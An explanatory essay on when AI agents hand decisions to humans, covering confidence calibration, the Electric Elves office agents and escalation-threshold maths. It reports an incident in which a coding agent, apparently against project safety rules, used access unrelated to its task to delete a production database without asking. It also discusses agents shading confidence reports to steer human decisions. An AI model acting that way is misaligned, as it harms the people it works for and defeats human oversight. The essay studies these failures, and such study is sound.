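# Agent-initiated transfer of control when the agent's confidence may be unreliable

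## Who decides when the human is asked

A system with adjustable autonomy changes, while it runs, how much it decides alone and how much it leaves to others, usually people. A transfer of control passes the right to make a particular decision from one party to another. In some designs, a human supervisor chooses when this happens. In others, the system estimates how likely it is to be right and stops to ask a person when the estimate is low. But the estimate may be wrong, and a system with something to gain may not report it faithfully.

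An agent that runs into a problem may have to choose between asking a human and continuing alone, as in an April 2026 accident at PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, as reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy kept separate from the live system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Instead of stopping to ask, it found a way into the company's cloud storage that had nothing to do with its task, and took nine seconds to delete a storage volume that held the production database and the latest backups. The cloud provider later recovered the recent data.

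When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". In another passage, which appears in Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. If the agent did act on that guess, it was confident and wrong. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns that a language model builds such a text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The apology is therefore weak evidence of what the agent estimated before it acted, and Crane could see only that it had not asked.

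Researchers who study language models call it escalation when an agent transfers a decision to a human on its own initiative. Delegation is the opposite move, in which a human lets the agent carry out a task.

### Why the agent gets the choice

Requiring a human to approve everything the agent does, the obvious fix, appears to be a weak safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked roughly this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers swapped one prompt in each coding session for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

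Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so a careful owner might do much better. Neither fact explains the decline over a session as easily.

Human approval also works less well as tasks grow more complex. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that humans had some part in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes.

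*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes two conflicting goals. The agent should hand a decision to whoever will make it best, which is often the human. It should also interrupt the human as little as possible, because interruptions burden people and the human may answer late or never. The researchers' own office agents, the Electric Elves, faced this conflict every day. Users knew far better than the software whether they would make it to a meeting, but the software could not keep asking them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

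So someone has to sort the decisions that deserve a human from those that don't, and the sorting has to happen at every step. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, note that whenever an agent makes a tool call, generates a reply or commits a change, it is also choosing not to ask. The human is absent from most of those moments. The agent is there for all of them. (A second automatic system could be there too, and Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is one, but that only moves the sorting to another machine.)

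Designers have tried various rules for when an agent should hand a decision to a human. Scerri and colleagues list several from the 1990s. Under one, the agent transfers control when it expects the human's decision to give a better result than its own, after weighing all the drawbacks. Under another, it does so whenever its uncertainty is high. Other systems transfer control when a mistake could cause serious harm, or when the agent lacks the ability to decide at all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a simpler rule for language models, in which the agent estimates its probability of being right and escalates if this falls below a fixed escalation threshold. All of these rules require a judgement about the agent's competence or the stakes, and in practice the agent makes that judgement.

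### What it means for confidence to be good

"Confidence" can mean an agent's confidence estimate, which is its internal probability that its answer or action is right, or its confidence report, which is what it tells others about that probability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between the uncertainty in a model's wording and the uncertainty in its internal state. The report can differ from the estimate without any intent to mislead, because a model's phrasing can track its internal state poorly.

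Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

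These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Three calendar assistants each propose a new time for the same ten appointments and estimate the probability that the user will be happy with each change. The user would be happy with six of the changes.

| Appointment | Proposed change | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
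| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Yona and colleagues use the case of Assistant A to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. It gives every proposal 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Assistant B has perfect discrimination, since every right proposal gets a higher number than every wrong one, but it is very overconfident: its confidence averages about 0.95, and its success rate is 0.6. Assistant C is calibrated (four of its five 0.80s are right, and two of its five 0.40s) and discriminates somewhat. These numbers come out exactly because they are made up, and ten real cases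 would be far too few to measure calibration.

With the escalation threshold at 0.75, Assistant A asks about all ten appointments, so the user might as well have done the job alone. Assistant B asks about none and gets four wrong. Assistant C asks about five, two of them needlessly, and gets one wrong of the five it handles itself. Someone who had watched B for long enough could fix it by raising its threshold to 0.95, so that it asks about exactly the four bad proposals, but no threshold would fix A.

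The standard score for discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A gets 0.5, the score of a coin flip, and B gets 1. C gets 0.71, which is realistic, since language models answering factual questions mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 in the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To get the error rate down to 5%, the model had to hold back 52% of its correct answers, all of which a human would have to check if the model passed them on instead.

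Psychologists made the same distinction for people much earlier. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call a person's general level of confidence "bias" and their ability to tell their own right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity". They warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes the two up. A shy subject who rates every answer low may get a poor correlation despite having good insight.

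A model's reported confidence can also differ from its own estimate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state, the agreement among their answers, and a signal from inside the network. The expected calibration errors of the three signals were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied much more across its confidence levels. The comparison isn't clean, because these pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can carry information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

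### Two places to put the gate

With an agent-side gate, the agent applies the confidence threshold, and the human sees only the requests the agent sends. With a human-side gate, the human reads the agent's confidence report and decides whether the agent may proceed. Many products combine the two. Claude Code's permission prompts were a crude human-side gate that showed the user the command but no confidence figure, and the agent could also stop on its own to ask a question.

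Under an agent-side gate, the only sign of a wrong or dishonest estimate is a question the user never receives. With such a gate set at 0.75, Assistant B sends its user nothing. An assistant that was right ten times out of ten would also send nothing, so the user cannot tell the two apart that day. Under a human-side gate, the user has a record of B's ten estimates and, once the four bad changes are discovered, can see that a 0.90 from B is very unreliable.

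Reviewing the questions an agent asks reveals little about the cases where it should have asked but didn't, because those questions come from cases where it recognized its own uncertainty. People noticed the PocketOS deletion because it took down a live database. A less visible mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed for months.

Anthropic found in its usage data that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. A count of stops probably can't settle this, because it leaves out the moments when the agent should have stopped but didn't.

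The human-side gate is not always the better choice. It brings back the workload, and with it the problem of users approving 97% of requests. It also lets the agent's reported confidence directly affect what the agent may do next, which matters if the agent cares what it is allowed to do.

### Three ways it goes wrong

A missing question can have quite different causes.

The simplest problem is that **the estimate is wrong** and the agent is confident in a mistaken answer. One source of this error is especially a problem for agents deciding whether to escalate, because they are always judging their own proposals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user, whether or not it was correct. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence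 was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

**An agent's confidence estimate can also be right while the agent expresses it or acts on it badly.** *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model, did drive its decisions to abstain from answering. But without an explicit threshold, the model tended to keep answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, it put too little weight on its own confidence, so a one-point increase in confidence offset only about two thirds of a point of increase in the threshold.

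DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured each model's threshold for escalating separately from its confidence in its own accuracy. They first told the model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Then they withheld the figure and inferred the model's assumed accuracy from how often it escalated. The two measures were largely unrelated. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B assumed that it was right 97% of the time, when the models' actual average was between 75% and 80%, yet it was among the models most inclined to escalate, so its escalation rate alone would hide its overconfidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most tasks but still preferred to act at an accuracy of around 53%.

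Lastly, **the agent may choose its report for the effect it will have**. Even if its estimate is excellent, it may state a higher or lower number to influence what the human does, which is strategic shading. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception. They note that influence need not involve a false statement, since selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. With an agent-side gate, the agent can continue without reporting anything, and the user will take its silence for confidence.

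The PocketOS reports fit more than one explanation. The agent may have been sure that it was deleting a test volume, or it may have had doubts and gone ahead anyway, against explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Nothing in the reports suggests that it hid a doubt to get its way, though its later apology may well just reflect what an angry customer wants to read. The distinction matters because better self-knowledge can correct a wrong confidence estimate, but it would only help an agent that shades its reports to do so more precisely.

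Each failure raises different questions. If a confidence estimate is off by ten points, how much earlier or later does the agent hand over control, and who bears the consequences? Can current language models predict their own errors well enough for any threshold to work, and can training teach them to use that ability? In the off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that is unsure what a human wants, the machine has a reason to let the human overrule it. Does that reason still hold when the machine's uncertainty is itself mistaken? When does an agent gain by overstating its confidence, and when by understating it? Can rewards be designed so that the agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly? If not, what can a human check without relying on the agent's report?

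## How the Electric Elves agents handed over decisions

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave each member a software agent. The agents worked day and night for about seven months, helping to run the group's meetings. The project, Electric Elves, aimed to relieve people of the everyday tasks that hold an organisation together, such as monitoring activities, gathering information and keeping everyone informed (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002, *Electric Elves*). *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) describes other applications that scheduled visitors and monitored travel. The travel-monitoring agents eventually went to DARPA, the US military's research agency, "where things did not go exactly as planned".

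The researchers named each office agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, answer an invitation to give a research talk, order lunch, and post its user's location on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on the office workstation, a Palm VII organiser or a mobile phone. A GPS receiver attached to the Palm gave the user's approximate location. The Fridays also exchanged messages, so when one user was going to be late, the other attendees' agents could tell them.

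Friday had to choose between asking and acting alone in four kinds of decision:

- whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time
- whether to close an auction for a role, such as presenter at the weekly research meeting
- whether its user was willing to take on an open role
- whether to order lunch, and what to order

In the auctions, each user's Friday agent bid on their behalf, stating whether they were able and willing to take the role. An auctioneer agent then decided whether to wait for better bids, pick a winner, or leave the choice to the human team leader, who might object to the same person presenting every week. The meeting decision came up most often, and Scerri and colleagues call it the hardest. If Friday wrongly announced that its user wasn't coming, the meeting might go ahead without someone who was on the way. If it announced nothing while it waited for the user's answer,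 everyone else was left waiting in the meeting room.

The 1990s rules based on expected results, uncertainty or possible harm did not account for the people in the meeting room. The rules could also conflict. For example, an agent that was very unsure about something trivial would ask under the uncertainty rule but act under the harm rule. Under all three rules, the agent chose only once whether to hand over the decision, and if it did, it waited as long as the answer took.

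Asking the user works when the answer comes quickly. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz built at the end of the 1990s, estimated the probability that its user had a particular goal and then acted, did nothing or opened a dialog. LookOut's user was sitting at the computer, but Friday's user might be in a corridor, in a car or on a plane, and Friday often couldn't tell whether a message had reached them.

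### The decision trees

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial with five users and their real meetings. Each agent learned two decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests on facts such as where the meeting was, how many people were attending and where the user was at the time. The first tree predicted what the user would want done, for example a five-minute delay or a cancellation. The second predicted whether the user would want Friday to do it without asking. The agents learned from the user's answers in a dialog box, where the user picked an action and ticked whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

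The researchers reported results for two of the more experienced users. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different remedy for nearly every meeting, so the agent kept getting it wrong and was never allowed to decide alone. Both users seem to have judged their agents sensibly, but thirty meetings across two users are too few to show much about rare, serious mistakes.

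Those appeared once the agents were running around the clock. At first, a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for its user while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Scerri and colleagues list four of the failures that followed:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
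- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The agent that delayed a meeting 50 times was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the other attendees' annoyance, which grew with every delay. The cancellations happened because the second tree predicted whether the user would permit Friday to act alone, not whether Friday was likely to be right, and neither tree included how much harm a mistake would do. The time limit made this worse by letting Friday decide in exactly the cases where it had learned to leave the decision to the user. Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might eventually have learned to handle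 all of this, but only with a very large amount of training data.

### From one transfer to a sequence

The transfer-of-control strategy replaced the one-shot rules. It is a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until someone makes the decision. H means handing the decision to the human user, A means giving it to the agent, and a number in brackets limits how long the agent will wait. In H(5)A, the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, and decides alone if no answer has come. The one-shot rules amount to a choice between the two shortest strategies, H and A.

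A third letter, D, stands for a change in the team's arrangements that buys time. For Friday, this usually meant postponing the meeting. In the strategy HDA, Friday asks its user, postpones the meeting if it hears nothing, and finally decides alone. In ADH, an agent first tries to decide for itself, buys time if it is too busy to finish, and then asks a human. Being able to take the decision back makes it less risky to ask someone who knows the answer but is hard to reach.

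To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each from four ingredients:

- **Decision quality**, Qᴴ(t) for the human and Qᴬ(t) for the agent. This is the average value of the decision that each would make at time t, taking into account both how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost.
- **Response probability**, P(t), which describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment after the agent asks.
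- **Wait cost**, W(t), the total cost to the team of having no decision by time t. It never falls as time passes, and it stops growing at some deadline.
- **The price and size of a delay.** Postponing a meeting has an immediate cost, and in return it moves the wait cost back to an earlier and cheaper point. If Friday postpones by 15 minutes just as a meeting is due to start, the cost of having no decision drops to what it was 15 minutes before the start.

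For the strategy "ask, then decide alone at time T", the expected utility is

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Qᴴ(t) − W(t)] dt + R(T) · [Qᴬ(T) − W(T)]

where R(T) is the probability that the user has still not answered by time T. The first part covers the cases in which the user answers in time. It takes the value of the user's decision at each moment, subtracts the cost of having waited until then, and weights the result by the chance that the answer arrives at that moment. The second part covers the remaining cases, in which the team has paid for the whole wait and gets only the agent's decision.

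Differentiating this expression gives the best T. In a simple version of the model from Scerri and colleagues, both decision qualities stay constant, the user is equally likely to answer at any moment, and the wait cost grows exponentially. In that version, the agent should take the decision back when the cost of waiting one more minute equals the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be.

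Suppose that the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4, and that the penalty for waiting starts at 0.3 and grows by about 35% a minute. These numbers are invented, but the response times are the averages the researchers used: five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one carrying a Palm. With the user at the workstation, Friday should wait about 8.6 minutes before deciding alone. The user will answer within that time in 82% of cases, and the expected result is 7.4, compared with 3.7 if Friday decides alone immediately. With the user on the Palm, who knows just as much but takes longer to answer, Friday should decide alone after about 21 seconds, and asking first improves the expected result by only 0.002.

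### Three lemmas

Scerri and colleagues proved three results about which steps are worth including. Lemma 1 gives the condition for taking control back. A strategy that leaves the decision with the user improves if the agent eventually takes it back whenever, at some time t before the deadline L,

∫ₜᴸ P(s) · W(s) ds − W(t) > Qᴴ(t) − Qᴬ(t)

The left side is the additional loss the team can expect if the agent keeps waiting, and the right side is how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's. The formula makes sense if P(s) is the chance of an answer at time s given that none has come by time t. The condition is easier to meet when losses from delay rise quickly, when the user is slow to answer, or when the agent is nearly as good at the decision as the user.

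But the agent shouldn't always take control back. If the wait cost rises at a steady rate and the user is equally likely to answer at any moment, the agent faces the same choice after an hour as it did after a minute. If it was right to ask, it should keep waiting, even though the total wait cost may become very large. A time limit helps when the wait cost accelerates, as it does when a room full of people is waiting.

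Under Lemma 2, a delay is worth including if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the delay's own cost. In Scerri and colleagues' worked example, delays help most when the user's chance of answering is neither very low nor very high. A user who is almost certain not to reply is unlikely to do so in the extra time, and one who is about to reply doesn't need it.

According to Lemma 3, the best strategy can have any number of delays, depending on the costs, qualities and response probabilities. In practice the number is usually small, because each postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the last. A first delay can also make a second less useful by slowing the growth of the wait cost.

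Together, the lemmas imply that no strategy is best in every situation, which explains why the five-minute time limit had failed. H(5)A works well when Friday's judgement is about as good as its user's. It does very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as Friday's, which the researchers thought was realistic for some meetings.

### Turning the strategies into behaviour

A single strategy worked out in advance would soon be out of date because users moved around. When someone left the office for the car park, they became much slower to answer, and Friday's best strategy changed too. The researchers therefore gave Friday a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each move. A standard algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly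 updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This produces a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

For a meeting, the state included who held the decision, whether the user had replied, the originally scheduled time, the time left before the meeting, and the user's location. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the model divided time very finely. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. In one policy, Friday asks its user, waits, and then postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

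The reward added up several terms:

- the value of an answer from the user
- a penalty for moving the meeting, which depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how long remained before the original start
- a penalty for keeping the attendees waiting, which grew with the user's lateness
- the value of the meeting taking place, plus an extra amount if the user was there
- the cost of asking, which was higher for a message to a phone than for a dialog box

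A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, which prevented Friday from delaying a meeting 50 times, as it had once done. Within that limit, one long delay usually scored better than several short ones. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling anything. When it was likely to make a bad decision and the user hadn't answered, it could postpone the meeting instead of guessing.

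Scerri and colleagues compared the MDP's policies with the expected utilities from their simpler equations, using cases in which the user stayed in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, delay, then decide (HDA) | MDP's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
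| Small, active, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, active, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, passive, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large, passive, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

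Waiting indefinitely scores very badly in every row, because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially in the equations. Asking first is usually worth more than twice as much as deciding alone. It adds nothing for a passive participant in a large meeting who is away from the department, because that person is slow to answer and many people are waiting. The MDP often postponed the meeting before asking, so that its uncertainty had time to shrink. The simpler equations left out these early delays. Apart from that and a small discrepancy in one case, the researchers found that the two approaches agreed. This is good evidence that the MDP worked as its designers intended, but weaker evidence that their penalties and probabilities were right, because both sets of results depended on them.

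### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten personal Friday agents running at once. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these delays on its own, and the users made the rest.

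The agents settled five of the seven auctions for research meeting presenters without human help. People chose the presenters in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One auction closed after only four of the nine users had bid. In another, the winner had bid as willing but not capable.

The researchers later noticed that the auctions were much alike. Each sought a presenter for the same kind of meeting, and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so by their own theory a single strategy should have been enough. They replaced the MDP's general code with three lines that implemented HA and replayed the logs of three auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the three lines would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left. In the three-line version, the agent's estimate of its own decision quality was proportional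 to the number of bids received.

People in the group sent very few emails about meeting delays while the system was running. They ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered aloud about marketing to computers. Some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. Some disliked having their location posted on a web page, and there were worries about the credit card numbers Friday used to order food. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on the project, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) also drew lessons about privacy and the social norms of an office.

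Scerri and colleagues' strongest evidence for the MDP is that none of the four kinds of failure happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. But there was no comparison group, and several of the users had built the system. Scerri and colleagues also chose the new penalties after seeing what had gone wrong, so the penalties were likely to prevent those particular failures. The deployment shows that the MDP could work for months in a real office with fairly forgiving users. It is much harder to say how the MDP would have handled a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to penalise.

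### When Friday asked most

In further experiments, the researchers varied one reward weight at a time and counted the states in which the resulting policy would have Friday ask its user. Real meetings would rarely reach some of these states, so the counts don't measure how often users would be interrupted.

They first varied the penalty for changing the meeting. Friday asked the user most often when the penalty was moderate and acted alone more often when it was very low or very high. When the penalty is low, a mistaken delay does little harm, so Friday has little reason to bother the user. When it is very high, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't move the meeting, and it announces that the user won't attend. The choice is close enough for the user's answer to be worth the interruption only when the penalty is in between. Scerri and colleagues said that nobody had reported this pattern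 before.

Raising the penalty for keeping teammates waiting also made Friday ask more often and then less often, but for a partly different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday acted alone because its mistakes did little harm. When the penalty was high, it acted alone because waiting would have been too harmful, even though its decisions were poor. An observer who saw only that Friday had stopped asking could not have told whether it was confident or had no time to wait.

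The number of asks also fell when the researchers lengthened the user's expected response time. It stayed nearly flat until the expected wait outweighed the benefit of the user's better judgement, and then dropped quickly. The policy was less stable when they varied the value of holding the meeting without the user, a weight that changes both the rewards for Friday's main actions and the expected quality of its decisions.

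At the settings the group used, small changes in the weights made little difference, so modest errors in the costs would not have affected users much. At some other settings, a small change altered the policy dramatically, and the researchers warned that the method could be sensitive in other applications.

The researchers also tested whether strategies with several steps would be useful beyond Electric Elves. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, always including an agent that could answer immediately but made the worst decisions. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When wait costs were very low, the best strategy tended to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When they were high, it tended to give that decision-maker a brief chance before the agent took over. Longer and more varied strategies were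 best at intermediate costs. These results support using strategies with several steps more widely, but the simulated wait costs all grew exponentially, which makes taking control back especially valuable.

The equations also reproduced the general pattern of results from an earlier experiment with remotely operated robots. In that experiment, the more a robot could do on its own, the less its performance suffered when the operator neglected it. Here too the match was only qualitative, and the researchers chose the parameters themselves.

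### Where the agent's confidence enters

The closest thing to a single confidence score in Friday's model is Qᴬ, the expected quality of the agent's own decision, which combines the probability of a mistake with the harm it would do. Qᴬ could therefore change depending on how much harm moving a meeting would do, even when Friday's information about its user stayed the same. A language model's confidence estimate is a probability of being right, which is only one part of Qᴬ.

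Friday couldn't observe what its user intended, so the MDP used the user's location as a stand-in. For example, someone who is away from the department shortly before a meeting is unlikely to arrive on time. The designers supplied the probability that a user would move from one place to another in a given interval, and Friday calculated the likely lateness from that. According to Scerri and colleagues, Friday would then choose the best strategy, provided the designer had correctly modeled how well people decide and how quickly they answer. The designers knew that users might have better information about themselves, so they let users forbid or require particular actions. But Scerri and colleagues published no figures on how often Friday's predictions about its user came true, and an error in those predictions would change when Friday asked for a decision.

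Later work gave agents a better way to represent their doubts about the user. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) worked on partially observable MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the true state and so keeps a probability for each possible one. They made two of the fastest exact algorithms for these models about ten times faster, with the aim of using them in assistants that reschedule meetings. Such an agent can allow for the chance that its user is in the building but not coming to the meeting. It still needs someone to supply the probabilities, or enough data to learn them.

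Friday's task was also to choose the actions with the highest expected utility for the whole team, and its reward gave it no reason to seek or avoid control for its own sake. The reward included little about the user's own preferences. It penalized interrupting users and rewarded their presence at the meeting, but had no term for whether they wanted to go, so users who would rather not go had to say so when Friday asked.

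When users did answer, Friday's model treated their answers as correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, the model treated it as certain that the user would arrive on time for the postponed meeting. This was reasonable for a question about the user's own plans, although people can misjudge when they will arrive. It would be much less reasonable where the human knows less than the agent about part of the problem. The assumption also made asking look better than it was, since the only drawbacks of asking in the model were the interruption and the wait.

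The group's later work still focused on people being slow to respond. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to large numbers of drones working with a few people, so that the drones could use human judgement without delays disrupting their coordination.

Tambe and two other colleagues dropped the assumption of correct answers four years later in *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), writing that planning for adjustable autonomy had until then "assumed the infallibility of human decisions". They had been working on a disaster simulation in which a human commander sent fire engines to burning buildings. The commander could see the whole city but couldn't keep up with what each fire engine was facing, and following the commander's advice sometimes made the team perform worse.

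In their model, the human and the agents can disagree. If the agents believe that a human decision will substantially reduce the team's reward, they can carry it out anyway or try to resolve the disagreement. Resolving it takes an uncertain amount of time, and the fire may spread before they finish, so the best choice depends on how long remains. In one example, where disagreements took nine seconds on average to resolve, it made sense to try to resolve a human's objection to an agent's decision only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

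The researchers tested the method with six fire engine agents and a simulated human, averaging the results over 50 runs. The method saved more buildings than always accepting the human's decision or always rejecting it. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but it was still statistically significant when resolving them took 12 seconds on average and the deadline was 8.7 seconds away.

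Schurr and colleagues kept the shared reward, so their agents object only to benefit the team. But an agent that may dispute a human's decision has to judge whether the human is mistaken, so its own estimate now matters even after it has asked the human. In the experiment, the researchers set the probability that an objection was useful at 0.5. Outside a simulation, the agent would have to estimate that probability itself.

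## How a wrong estimate moves the point of handover

An agent that estimates its own probabilities will get some of them wrong, and the harm this does depends largely on how burdensome it is to ask and how serious a mistake would be.

Leave waiting aside for now, and suppose that asking a human always costs c and always produces the right answer. An agent that acts alone pays nothing when it is right and w when it is wrong. If its probability of being right is p, acting alone costs (1 − p)w on average, so asking is cheaper when

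c < (1 − p)w, which is the same as p < 1 − c/w

The escalation threshold is therefore 1 − c/w. If asking a question is a quarter as bad as making a mistake, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If asking is a fiftieth as bad, the threshold is 98%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow and points out that it doesn't need exact probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A wrong estimate does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

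In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated c and w for content moderation. They based c, the cost of a review, on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and w, the cost of an error, on the business a company would lose when customers left. They set c at about 0.64 of w, which gives a threshold of 0.36. Instead of using that figure, they tested thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data, and the one with the lowest cost was consistently near 0.5. Part of the gap probably comes from their cost formula, which counts every error twice by charging for errors the system misses and giving credit for errors it catches. By that formula, the best threshold for a perfect estimate would be 0.68.

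DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about the basic rule. The first is that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost when the agent's estimates are right. The second covers an agent whose estimate is always off by the same amount μ, so that it estimates p + μ when the true value is p. Such an agent asks when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. An agent that is ten points overconfident and has a threshold of 0.75 therefore really uses a threshold of 0.65. They prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction.

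Both theorems hold only if some cases lie near the threshold. If an agent's true chances were always either 0.3 or 0.95, a threshold of 0.6 would work as well as one of 0.75, and ten points of bias would do no harm.

### An agent that is 15 points too sure

Suppose that asking carries a loss of 1, a mistake carries a loss of 4, and the agent's true chances of being right are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The agent should then ask when its chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.75. With a perfect estimate, it asks in the lower half of cases, with a loss of 1 each time. It acts alone in the upper half, where it is wrong one time in eight and the average loss is 0.5. The average loss over all cases is 0.75. Always asking would give an average loss of 1, and so would always acting, because the agent would be wrong a quarter of the time.

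If the agent is 15 points overconfident, it estimates a 0.75 chance of success when the true chance is 0.60. It therefore asks only about cases where the true chance is below 0.60, and the average loss rises to 0.84. At 25 points of overconfidence, it never asks, and the average loss reaches 1.00. A rule that ignored the agent's estimates would then do equally well.

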